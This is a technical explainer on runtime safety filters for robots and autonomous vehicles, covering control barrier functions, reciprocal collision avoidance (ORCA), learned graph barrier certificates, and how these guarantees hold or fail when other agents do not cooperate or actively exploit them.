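# Runtime safety filters when the other agents are also learning and adapting

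## What is a runtime safety filter, and what does it assume about other agents?

A runtime safety filter is a component that checks each action an autonomous system is about to take and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state. Engineers use these filters on drones, legged robots and self-driving cars, often because a neural network chooses the actions and nobody can prove in advance that all of its choices are safe. The best-known families in multi-robot work are control barrier functions (CBFs), optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) and shields. CBFs limit how fast a numerical measure of safety may fall. In ORCA, each of two robots on a collision course makes half the needed change of velocity. Engineers compute shields from a formal specification of what must never happen.

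Much of the theory treats everything outside the robot as a disturbance, like wind or a worn motor. People and other robots fit that category badly because they choose what they do, and they may choose differently once they have seen how the filter reacts.

### Propose, check, intervene

The agent's own policy is the rule, written by hand or learned, that turns a situation into an action. Many times a second, it proposes a nominal action, such as an acceleration or a steering angle, and a monitor tests the proposal. An action that passes goes to the motors unchanged; otherwise, an intervention scheme corrects or replaces it. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that fits most known designs into this framework, adds a fallback policy, such as braking to a halt. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe after the proposed action. This keeps a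 safe fallback available, though the robot may complete a whole mission without using it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, distinguishes filters that hand control to a backup controller from filters that adjust the control signal gradually. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), switching in principle restricts the robot least because it leaves the policy's actions unchanged until the last moment. But if the policy keeps driving the robot towards the safety limit, the robot jerks as control switches back and forth. Gradual adjustment gives smoother motion by solving at every cycle for the permitted action closest to the nominal one.

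Either design is attractive because one team can build the filter without knowing the task, and another can train the policy without worrying about safety. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter, which overrides only those actions that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe region, still lets the robot reach the best performance open to any safe policy. Perfect filters are rare, however, because the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the robot and becomes impractical beyond about six. Filters for more complicated machines use either a smaller safe region or a learned approximation, which is unproven unless someone verifies it separately.

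### Safe sets, and a robot approaching a wall

A robot driving straight at a wall at 2 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 1 metre per second squared, needs 2 metres to stop. A filter that forbade only contact with the wall would be useless, because a robot half a metre away at full speed has not yet hit anything but can no longer avoid the wall. The safe set, which is the set of states the filter is meant to keep the system inside, is therefore smaller than the set of states without a collision. It contains every combination of distance and speed from which the robot can still stop in time: at least 2 metres at full speed, at least half a metre at half speed, and any distance when stationary. Wang and colleagues computed the same effect for a small vehicle on a race track, where the safe region shrinks inwards from the track's edges as the vehicle goes faster.

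A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it. In the example of the robot and the wall, the spare distance is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Under full braking, both distances shrink at the same rate, so the spare distance stays constant. The filter allows a nominal action if it would leave some spare distance, and otherwise applies full braking. The states where the spare distance is at least zero therefore form a forward invariant set, and a robot that starts in one of them never hits the wall.

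Wang and colleagues distinguish two properties that this argument combines. The set is control invariant because, from every state in it, some action keeps the robot inside. It is forward invariant only if the controller in charge takes such an action, which the filter ensures. The robot therefore stays in the set whatever the policy proposes, even full acceleration toward the wall.

It is easy to find some safe set, but hard to find one large enough to be useful. A robot that never moves is safe, but as Hsu and colleagues point out, some customers may not want it. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that couldn't find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

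The guarantee is also conditional. It assumes the brakes deliver a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, so it can fail on a wet floor. Hsu and colleagues call the set of such conditions the operational design domain, a term from the self-driving industry, and they include the behaviour of nearby agents in it along with terrain and weather.

### A second agent

Now replace the wall with another robot, coming the other way down a corridor at 2 metres per second with identical brakes. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes the general situation in one line:

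x(t+1) = f( x(t), u_ego(t), u_other(t) )

The next state depends on the present state, on the robot's own action and on the other agent's action. The filter controls only u_ego.

Suppose the gap between the robots is 5 metres. If both brake now, each needs 2 metres and they stop 1 metre apart. If the other robot keeps its speed, they collide after about a second and a half, even if the first robot immediately brakes as hard as it can. Whether this state is in the safe set therefore depends on what the filter assumes about the other robot. Better sensors would not resolve this, because the missing information is what the other robot will do next.

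In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021) give each robot two filters. The filter for cooperative neighbours relies on the braking power of both the robot and its neighbour, while the filter for obstacles relies only on the robot's own. They call the second filter non-cooperative, but in their worked example it assumes the obstacle is stationary, so neither filter covers an agent that moves and does not cooperate.

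Sometimes no filter can guarantee that the robots won't collide. If the first robot has a dead end behind it and the other can keep driving toward it indefinitely, no gap is large enough. A designer can then weaken the guarantee to something like "no collision that is this robot's fault". Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed such a rule in *Turning Safety into Competence* for a game between two four-legged robots. Their rule blames whichever robot was approaching the other faster.

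### What a designer can assume about the other agent's action

**The other agents may do anything within stated limits.** A worst-case filter permits an action only if the agent can stay safe whatever the others do within those limits, even if they are trying to cause a crash. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) applies this to robots that cannot know one another's control inputs. Each robot tests its own action against the worst combination of actions by the rest. If a single robot's test passes, the safety condition holds for the whole group, whatever the others choose. However, a robot may find no permissible action in a state where a central controller, choosing for every robot at once, would have found one. In the extreme case, known as the freezing robot problem, the robot stops moving because it has to allow for too many possible futures.

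The filter's safety then depends on the limits it assumes for other agents' behavior. For road vehicles, IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering standards body IEEE, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model must at least consider. The working group's overview, IEEE (2022), starts from ordinary driving, where people allow for what is "reasonably foreseeable". The standard defines this as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Drivers following a car do not usually allow for the hardest braking physics permits, or for every pedestrian leaping sideways into the road. The standard names the quantities to bound, such as a leading vehicle's braking or a pedestrian's speed, but writes the bounds as symbols, without numerical values.

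Choosing the numbers is hard. The studies that the working group collected give top speeds of 1.8 metres per second for walking pedestrians, 4.0 for joggers and 12.4 for runners. A car that allowed for 12.4 from everyone on the pavement would barely move in a city, but allowing for only 1.8 would provide no guarantee about a person running for a bus. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system.

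**A filter can assume that the other agents will keep a contract.** A contract is a set of obligations, one per agent, that together imply safety if every agent meets its own. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. For instance, 1 could mean going through a doorway wide enough for only one robot. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither may ever go. If the contract obliges the second agent always to wait, the first may go.

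In the general case, each agent relies on the others to meet their obligations while it meets its own. This looks circular, so Adalat and colleagues certify all the obligations at once. The larger difficulty is that their proof covers only agents that all run the matching filters, and a pedestrian or another company's robot has not agreed to any obligations.

**The other agent will act much as it has before or as predicted.** The filter starts with broad limits on what the agent might do and narrows them as evidence comes in. In Hu's example, a car approaches a person on the road who could be a pedestrian, with a top speed of about 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, with a top speed of about 8. The filter guards against both while both remain plausible. When the estimated probability of one falls below a threshold (here 0.2), the filter drops it from the calculation, which usually gives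 the car more room to move.

Adapting in this way allows more freedom, but Hsu and colleagues observe that such filters usually lose the guarantee of safety for all time unless the designer adds further assumptions about how people behave. Filters built on probabilities have a related weakness, since another agent may do something that the prediction rated as unlikely. Hu tested against an opponent trained to cause trouble, and it learned to move in ways that kept the car from identifying which kind of person it was facing.

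### How other agents change

All of these assumptions are statements about future behaviour, and "the other agents are learning" can mean several different things for them.

During training, several agents may update their policies at the same time, so each one practises against partners that will soon act differently. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it affects safety as well as skill. Wu and colleagues point out that a policy that keeps its violations within a budget against its training opponents may exceed that budget against a new opponent, because the opponent's strategy determines which situations come up.

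Agents may also adapt during deployment, even if none of them has a plan. A robot's policy may keep updating in the field, or a commuter who passes the same delivery robot every morning may get used to it and stop giving way.

Another agent may work out how the filter will react and exploit that reaction, as when a pedestrian steps into the road because the car is certain to stop. The pedestrian relies on the filter working, whereas a deliberate attacker tries to make it fail by searching for the states in which the designer's assumption is weakest.

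If another agent changes its behaviour but still satisfies the assumption behind the filter's safety proof, the guarantee still holds, however strange the new behaviour looks.

### Validity and exploitation

Validity concerns whether the safety property a filter is meant to guarantee still holds. Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second. German rules for automated vehicles, as IEEE quotes them, allow the designer to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. A leader braking that hard stops in 20 metres. If the follower takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 35 metres, so a filter would keep a gap of at least 15. But if the leader hits a stalled lorry and stops in 5 metres, the follower has only 20 metres in which to stop. The cars collide because the assumption was false, even though the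 filter worked as designed and no one gained from the collision.

Exploitation means gaining an advantage from the predictable reactions of another agent's safety filter, whether or not anyone becomes unsafe. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo, a driverless taxi, has the right of way, because she expects it to wait. She says it does, so there is no crash, but the taxi loses its turn. This is one driver's account, and it doesn't show which part of Waymo's software makes the car wait. A route planner that yields too readily would give her the same advantage as a safety filter, because she only needs to predict what the car will do.

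In competitive settings, exploitability measures how much a policy can lose in this way. Wu and colleagues define it as the value of the game, which is the payoff a player can secure with best play, minus the policy's payoff against the opponent best able to beat it. In an even game scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A policy that loses to that opponent seven times in ten and wins the rest averages −0.4, so its exploitability is 0.4. A perfect filter does not reduce the performance a lone robot can attain, but Wu and colleagues warn that this result does not carry over directly to competition, where a player's payoff and safety both depend on what the opponent does.

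A longer following gap protects the car against harder braking ahead, but other drivers are also more likely to cut into it. Waymo has moved toward less cautious driving instead. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said that overly passive cars become disruptive and that Waymo had been making its cars "confidently assertive". The same article describes a Waymo that began to accelerate when a pedestrian on a crosswalk had just cleared the front of the car.

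## How do control barrier functions share the work of avoiding a collision?

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of a system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. When two robots drive toward each other, both reduce h, so they share a single limit on how fast it may fall. The guarantee that they won't collide depends on how they divide that limit and whether each robot stays within its share.

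### The condition and the quadratic program

Engineers usually write CBF filters for control-affine systems, in which the action enters the equation of motion linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is how the state would change with the motors idle, and g(x)u is what the action u adds. The filter permits an action if

∇h(x) · ( f(x) + g(x)u ) ≥ −α( h(x) )

The left side is the rate of change of h. On the right, α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and increases with h. This means h can fall quickly when the system is far from the edge of the safe set but cannot fall at all on the edge. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where the constant γ is the gain. Then h(t) never drops below h(0)e^(−γt), which approaches zero without reaching it.

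To find the permitted action closest to the nominal action u_nom, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the available actions u, subject to the condition above

Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear, this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle fast enough to use on a moving robot.

The gain sets how cautious the filter is. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) varied the gain from 0.01 to 100 in simulations of many robots crossing the same space. Values between 0.1 and 10 made little difference, but fewer robots reached their goals at 0.01 and fewer stayed safe at 100.

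The filter fails if no available action meets the condition. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) therefore distinguishes a candidate CBF, which only describes a safe set, from a valid CBF, which also guarantees a permitted action in every safe state. For the robot driving at a wall, the spare distance is a valid CBF, but the distance to the wall is only a candidate. The paper notes that no general method produces valid CBFs for machines with limited motors and brakes, so engineers often use candidates without this guarantee.

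### Dividing the constraint between two robots

Suppose robots A and B face each other on a line, 3 metres apart, and must stay at least 1 metre apart. They control their speeds directly. Let h be the gap minus 1, so h starts at 2, and let the gain be 1 per second. Since h falls at the rate at which the gap closes, the CBF condition becomes

v_A + v_B ≤ h

where v_A and v_B are the robots' speeds toward each other. At the start, these may sum to at most 2 metres per second. If the robots always use the whole allowance, h(t) = 2e^(−t), and they creep toward the 1-metre gap without ever crossing it.

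A central computer can choose both speeds in one quadratic program. If A's nominal speed is 2 metres per second and B's is 0.5, their sum is 0.5 above the limit. The program lowers each speed by 0.25, so A drives at 1.75 and B at 0.25. The computer needs both nominal actions as input, and the program gets larger as agents are added. Zhang and colleagues could not run their central version with more than 32 agents.

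Alternatively, each robot solves its own program with half of the allowance:

v_A ≤ h/2 and v_B ≤ h/2

The two halves add up to the central condition. At the start, each robot may drive at 1 metre per second without knowing what the other plans to do. However, a quarter of their combined allowance goes unused, because A has to slow from 2 metres per second to 1 while B plans to drive at only 0.5.

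The shares don't have to be equal. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) gives the two robots in a pair weights that sum to one, which again recovers the central condition. The robot with the smaller weight may reduce h by less, so it does more of the avoiding. Robots further down the chain get smaller weights so that the robot under human control can manoeuvre more freely. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016), an early paper in this area, presents filters for teams that mix "cumbersome" and "agile" robots.

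Dividing the work of avoiding a collision poorly can leave one robot with a share it cannot carry out. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, choose the shares by optimisation to give the worst-placed robot as much room as possible. In 320 paired simulations, this cut the proportion of control steps with no permitted action from roughly 50% to 6.2%. Runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160.

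One robot can also carry the whole constraint:

v_A ≤ h − v_B

Making one robot responsible for the whole constraint is natural when the other object is a wall or a parked car, because the object's velocity, v_B, is then zero. Cooperating teams sometimes do this too, to reduce the number of constraints each robot must enforce. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) uses optimisation to assign each pair's constraint to one of the two robots, and *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction.

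Counting on a partner buys speed. Cai and colleagues build braking limits into h, so that two robots may approach each other at up to

√( 2 × combined maximum braking × (gap − minimum gap) )

If two robots are 3 metres apart, must stay at least 1 metre apart and can each brake at 1 metre per second squared, their closing speed can be at most about 2.8 metres per second. If one robot approaches a stationary object instead, the limit is 2.0 metres per second.

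### When the halves do not add up

Splitting the constraint can fail even when both robots satisfy their shares. In continuous time, the rate of change of h is the sum of one term for each robot, but real controllers hold each action for a short interval. According to Xu and colleagues, the robots' movements interact over that interval, so satisfying both shares no longer guarantees that the full constraint holds. The split still works when the robots move along a line, because the change in the gap is the sum of their separate contributions. In two dimensions, the new distance also depends on how the two movements combine.

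Their own filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a stop along its route, and limits how fast the smallest clearance in that prediction may shrink. Compared with recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, the filtered policies had a 14% shorter median travel time, with no collisions. The proof assumes that every automated vehicle cooperates and shares its state and route over a reliable link with no delay.

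A robot programmed to do its share of avoiding a collision may also be unable to do it. In *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, Jankovic and Santillo simulated two robots passing a third that stood still between them. The middle robot had no action that satisfied both of its constraints, and braking, the standard remedy, had no effect because it was already stationary. The other two each had a permitted action, but those actions assumed that the middle robot would do its share, so they kept moving and hit it.

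### When the other robot keeps its speed

Now suppose B ignores the filter and drives at a constant 1.5 metres per second, while A keeps to its half and drives as fast as that allows. Then h falls at the rate h/2 + 1.5, and starting from h = 2 the solution is

h(t) = −3 + 5e^(−t/2)

This reaches zero after about 1.02 seconds. By then, A has slowed from 1 metre per second to a stop, exactly as its filter requires. A then starts to back away, but too slowly, and the robots touch after about 1.83 seconds, even though A has followed its own rule throughout.

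A could instead satisfy the whole constraint alone. If it knows B's speed, it may drive forward at h − 1.5, which is 0.5 metres per second at the start. It has to stop after about 0.29 seconds and then reverse, at a speed that approaches 1.5 metres per second as the gap approaches 1 metre. Then h(t) = 2e^(−t), as if both robots were cooperating. The table shows how much this depends on A's information and motors.

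| What A does while B drives at 1.5 m/s | When the gap falls below 1 metre |
|---|---|
| Keeps to its half | 1.02 s |
| Carries the whole constraint but assumes B is stationary | 0.85 s |
| Carries the whole constraint, knows B's speed, can reverse at up to 1 m/s | 2.39 s |
| Carries the whole constraint, knows B's speed, can reverse at 1.5 m/s | Never |

Here, taking full responsibility for avoiding a collision is worse than taking half if A wrongly believes that B is standing still, because A then gives itself the entire allowance and initially drives at 2 metres per second.

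In the last row, the robots are safe provided that A has free space behind it, but B controls where both of them go. After ten seconds, B has exploited the filter's guarantee, which still holds, to advance 15 metres and drive A back by 13.

Jankovic and Santillo show that two robots that control acceleration can collide even when each one enforces the whole constraint. Each robot's filter accounts only for its own acceleration, so both can use the same slack in the constraint. In their simulation, two robots with identical filters collided while both were accelerating, even though each filter recalculated its action every 50 milliseconds.

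Jankovic and Santillo also tested a filter that compares the acceleration it calculated for each neighbour with the acceleration it measures, and corrects for the difference. With two robots, if one does not cooperate, the other takes on all of the collision avoidance, with an error that shrinks as the controller runs faster. In 100 simulated trials with five robots, this filter always found a permitted action, and the robots took an average of 12.8 seconds to reach their goals, compared with 13.0 under central control. When each pair of robots split the work equally instead, at least one robot ran out of permitted actions in 32 of the trials, and the trials that finished took an average of 17.3 seconds. The method relies on good measurements of the neighbours' acceleration, and Jankovic and Santillo give no general proof for more than two robots. Other filters adjust their CBF parameters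 to the observed behaviour of other agents, which gives those agents a reason to behave misleadingly.

### Certificates learned from simulation

On the line, anyone can write down h. For a drone with complicated dynamics and a changing set of neighbours it is much harder, so Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained neural networks to supply both h and the policy. Each agent i has its own state s_i and an observation o_i, which contains the states of its neighbours. Its network h_i(s_i, o_i) has to meet three conditions:

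1. h_i is at least zero in every state where the agent may start.
2. h_i is negative in every dangerous state, meaning one where the agent is too close to a neighbour.
3. Wherever h_i is at least zero, ∇_s h_i · f_i(s_i, u_i) + ∇_o h_i · ȯ_i + α(h_i) ≥ 0.

The third is the CBF condition with the rate of change of h_i split into two parts. The first part comes from the agent's own movement, which it controls through its action u_i. The second comes from ȯ_i, the rate at which its observation changes, which depends on what the neighbours do. In the line example, A's own part is −v_A and the observation part is −v_B.

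Qin and colleagues prove that if every agent starts with h_i at or above zero and the conditions hold for every agent, none ever enters a dangerous state. The proof applies the ordinary single-agent result to each agent in turn. An agent's own three conditions are enough to protect it, but it cannot make the third one true by itself. It chooses only u_i, and if a neighbour approaches faster than expected, the sum can turn negative even though the agent has followed its policy. The proposition therefore needs all agents to keep the same conditions, which Qin and colleagues describe as a contract among them.

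No formula gives ȯ_i in advance, so the researchers estimated the effect of the neighbours' behaviour from simulation. They ran all the agents in one environment and compared h_i at successive moments. Training penalised any violation of the three conditions. As the policies improved, the researchers ran the agents again to collect fresh data, and repeated this until training converged. The networks therefore learned how quickly neighbours that follow the same kind of policy approach.

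The method also corrects actions at run time. If an agent's action would violate the third condition, an optimiser adjusts the action step by step until the violation disappears or the optimiser reaches its step limit.

Qin and colleagues trained with 8 drones and tested with up to 1,024, moving through a simulated maze and a tunnel. The safety rate is the average share of time that drones spent at a safe distance. For 1,024 drones, it was 99.56% in the maze and 99.46% in the tunnel with the run-time correction, and 97.41% and 97.27% without it. At 99.56%, about four or five of the 1,024 drones were too close to something at a typical moment. They attribute the failures mainly to situations in which the conditions held on the training data but not in the test.

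The results were impressive in 2021 because the competing methods deteriorated with only 32 agents. They are little evidence of how the method would handle unfamiliar neighbours, though, because the additional drones ran copies of the original eight drones' networks. One ground-robot task did include hostile neighbours, with predators chasing prey and only the prey's safety counting. A certificate can therefore allow for uncooperative agents if similar agents were present during training.

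### What the graph versions changed

Later work from the same MIT group represents the team as a graph, with a link between any two agents close enough to sense each other. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) introduced the approach, and GCBF+ followed in 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2021 method did not distinguish between agents and obstacles, so it could be too cautious by treating a partner as an obstacle, or cause a collision by treating an obstacle as a partner. The graph labels each neighbour as an agent or an obstacle. The network also gives less weight to neighbours near the limit of sensing range, so h does not jump when one enters or leaves that range.

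The safety proof for the 2023 version covered only teams of a fixed size, so training with 8 agents did not guarantee safety for 1,000. Zhang and colleagues later proved that a single graph CBF can certify a team of any size, as long as it meets the CBF condition for every agent.

GCBF+ also changed how states are labeled safe during training. Earlier methods counted a state as safe if no collision had happened yet, even if the agent was moving too fast to stop. GCBF+ runs the current policy forward, typically for 32 steps, and labels a state safe only if no collision follows. The trained policy imitates the solution of the central quadratic program, so the agents don't have to solve that program while they move.

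The 2021 system checked and corrected actions during operation. GCBF+ dropped this run-time filter, partly because the filter in the 2023 version required agents to tell one another their actions. The GCBF+ policy has learned to act as if a filter were present, but there is no separate check if it makes a mistake.

GCBF+ measured safety more strictly, as the share of agents that get through an entire run without a collision. After training with 8 agents and 8 obstacles, more than 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals safely in a test with 128 obstacles. The paper reports a safety rate of over 80% across all the environments with more than 1,000 agents. On hardware, six small drones swapped places 32 times without a collision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying the trained networks is difficult and perhaps impossible.

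*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that also removes the need for a mathematical model of the robots' motion and for an existing policy that can do the task. In simulations with three agents, the method kept safety rates close to 100% and scored better on the task objective than the alternatives. It performed similarly with five and seven agents. Replacing the learned certificate with a simple hand-written one in a transport task lowered the safety rate by about 15%.

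Recent projects use these methods. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ as its controller. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains drones with the 2025 method in simulation before flying them. Its drones all run the same policy.

### Why a certificate need not hold for other agents

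The 2025 method shows most clearly why a learned certificate applies only to one population of policies. It fixes a joint policy for the whole team, and the certificate gives, for each state, the worst value the safety measure will ever reach if everyone follows that policy from then on. On the line, if both robots keep to their halves, the gap never falls below 1 metre, so the starting state is safe. If only B's policy changes, so that B drives at a constant 1.5 metres per second, the same starting state leads to a violation in about a second.

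The two robots could still stay safe together from the starting state if B went back to its old policy, but A cannot make B do so. For GCBF+, Zhang and colleagues state that the condition holds during operation if all other agents follow the policy used in training.

A hand-written split is easier to check than a learned certificate. B can learn any policy without affecting A's guarantee, as long as B's speed toward A stays at or below h/2. An outside engineer could test B against that limit without knowing A's policy. The learned certificates' condition adds up the effects of all the neighbours' actions without giving each neighbour a share, so a new agent has no limit of its own to be tested against, and the whole team needs testing again when it joins.

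Qin and colleagues derive a statistical bound on how often their conditions fail, but it applies only to situations drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Even a well-behaved newcomer, such as a cautious robot that stops much earlier than the others, might create queues or crossings that were rare in training, and the bound doesn't cover the network's errors there. The same problem arises when a familiar agent keeps learning after deployment, because its updated policy can lead the team into situations that weren't sampled for training.

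The graph papers include one encouraging test with an outsider, in the GCBF+ hardware experiments. A person carried an obstacle among the flying drones along a path that the controller did not know in advance, and the drones avoided it. The obstacle was the same size as a drone and no faster, and the person moved it arbitrarily instead of trying to cause a collision.

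## What does reciprocal collision avoidance promise if only one side reciprocates?

ORCA and other reciprocal collision avoidance methods rely on each robot to make its share of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision. A robot that satisfies only its half of a CBF constraint can hit one that ignores the other half. An ORCA robot usually avoids the collision, because it measures the other robot's velocity every cycle and makes half of the correction still needed. This works if the other robot holds its course, but not if it keeps steering back into the ORCA robot's path.

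### Velocity obstacles and the oscillation problem

Take two round robots, A and B, each with a radius of 0.5 metres. Their centres are 5 metres apart and they are driving almost exactly at each other at 2 metres per second each, so they will touch in one second. Whether they collide depends on A's velocity relative to B, which here is 4 metres per second toward B. The velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities that lead to a collision within a time horizon τ:

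VO = { v : ‖p − tv‖ ≤ r_A + r_B for some t between 0 and τ }

Here p is B's position relative to A, and r_A and r_B are the radii. On a plot of velocities, this set is a cone that opens toward B. Its tip is rounded off because slow approaches take longer than τ to end in a collision.

Fiorini and Shiller (1998), in *Motion planning in dynamic environments using velocity obstacles*, proposed that a robot should always pick a velocity outside the velocity obstacles around it. Their method suits obstacles that do not react. If two robots both use it, each swerves far enough to avoid the collision by itself. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008), in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, showed that the robots then oscillate. Once both have swerved, each robot's old velocity appears safe again, so both return to their original courses. This puts them back on a collision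 course, and they swerve again. *NH-TTC* (2019) reproduces this jerky motion in a simulation of two agents that each take full responsibility for avoiding the collision.

Van den Berg and colleagues' remedy, the reciprocal velocity obstacle (RVO), has each robot choose the average of its current velocity and one outside the velocity obstacle. After both have done so, the old velocities would still cause a collision, so neither robot goes back to them. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that the robots stay clear of each other if both pass on the same side, and that they will choose the same side if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. The robots can also split the avoidance unequally, such as 30% for A and 70% for B, as long as the shares add up to 100%.

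### How ORCA assigns the halves

*3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (Conroy, Bareiss and colleagues, 2014) reports that RVO still made groups of more than two robots oscillate. ORCA replaces each cone with a single straight boundary. If the relative velocity lies inside the velocity obstacle, the robot finds the nearest point on the obstacle's edge. The vector from the relative velocity to that point, u, is the smallest correction that avoids the collision. In the example, the sine of the cone's half-angle is 1/5 (the combined radius divided by the distance), so u has a length of 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 metres per second and points almost directly sideways.

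A may then choose any velocity v that satisfies

(v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

where n is the direction pointing straight out of the velocity obstacle at that edge. The permitted velocities form a half-plane. B's half-plane is the mirror image, with its boundary through v_B − u/2. If A and B each change velocity by 0.4 metres per second in opposite directions, their relative velocity changes by the full 0.8.

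A robot has one half-plane for each neighbour and picks the velocity within all of them that is closest to its preferred velocity. This is a small linear program, and *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) reports that an efficient implementation can handle thousands of neighbours in milliseconds. The preferred velocity is the nominal action, so ORCA can serve as a safety filter for any planner or for a human pilot.

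The guarantee requires both robots to follow the same rule. They must also know their relative position and velocity exactly, so that A and B calculate exactly opposite corrections, and they must be able to change velocity instantly.

Sensor noise can break the symmetry when robots meet almost head-on. Both may swerve toward the same side, and because their velocities change equally, their relative velocity stays the same. Conroy and colleagues call this a reciprocal dance, which people also do in corridors. They saw it in 28 of 108 flights with pairs of small quadrotors. The drones usually made only one wrong move, because the measurements improved as they got closer.

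### When the other robot holds its course

Suppose B ignores A and keeps a constant velocity. The full correction is 0.8 metres per second, and A makes only its half, leaving 0.4. At each later cycle, A measures the new relative velocity and makes half of the remaining correction, so the remainder falls to 0.2, then 0.1, and is 0.8/2^k after k cycles. Conroy and colleagues derive this exponential convergence for control steps so short that the robots barely move between them. They find the same for a robot that controls its acceleration, and conclude that slightly overestimating the robots' radii is enough in most practical cases.

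The length of the control step matters because the cone widens as the robots approach. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the missing correction falls a little more slowly, to 0.43, 0.24 and 0.13 metres per second. The robots' centres still pass 1 metre apart, to within a millimetre. With a step of 0.5 seconds, A makes only three corrections before the robots touch.

B can benefit from holding its course without making anyone unsafe, because A then does all of the avoiding. If B followed ORCA, it would have to correct its velocity by 0.4 metres per second.

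The flight tests offer limited support for the convergence result. Pilots steered two quadrotors at each other, ORCA corrected their commands, and none of the 108 flights ended in a collision. Conroy and colleagues report that this held even when pilots deliberately tried to cause one, but ORCA was normally still correcting their commands. One drone failed to cooperate in only six flights, when it lost track of the other and flew straight on. Six flights without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 39% at the 95% confidence level.

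### When the other robot steers back

"Non-cooperative" can have a narrow meaning in this literature. *Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Mobile Robots using Dynamic Vortex Potential Fields* (2022) defines a non-cooperative robot as one that moves at constant velocity and does not actively avoid others. The convergence result covers such a robot, but not one that responds to A.

Suppose that whenever A swerves by 0.4 metres per second, B swerves by the same amount in the same direction. A has removed half of the missing correction and B has put it back. In general, if B adds a new conflict of size a at each step, the missing correction c changes according to

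c_next = c/2 + a

and settles at 2a. With a = 0.4, it stays at 0.8.

| What B does | A's share | Missing correction at successive steps (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its half of the correction | Half | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| Keeps a constant velocity | Half | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Adds 0.4 m/s of conflict at each step | Half | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Adds 0.4 m/s of conflict at each step | All | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |

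Taking full responsibility only halves the problem. What remains is B's latest move, which A cannot measure until the next cycle.

At ten steps per second, B needs a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared to do this, and more as the cone widens. Ground robots can reach that acceleration. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) sets the same limit for a wheeled robot in its high-speed tests. A can still escape if it has a higher top speed, enough room and enough time. B's manoeuvre has the same effect as a reciprocal dance, but better measurements do not end it, because B is doing it on purpose.

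### Changing the share

A robot can estimate how much another agent will contribute to avoiding a collision. In AVOCADO, the method of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, the robot assigns each neighbour a degree of cooperation α between 0 and 1 and makes the remaining (1 − α) of the correction itself. ORCA is the case where α is always 0.5. The robot estimates α from how much of the neighbour's latest change of velocity is in the direction that helps avoid the collision. A neighbour that drives straight on soon gets a low α, so the robot makes most of the correction. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) instead uses a fuzzy logic controller to set the robot's share from the obstacle's velocity, acceleration and distance.

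A wrong starting estimate of how much another agent will cooperate can cause a crash before the robot corrects it. In head-on simulations, a robot that started with a high estimate hit an agent that ignored it. Two AVOCADO robots that both started with very low estimates also collided. AVOCADO explicitly assumes that other agents are not trying to force a collision.

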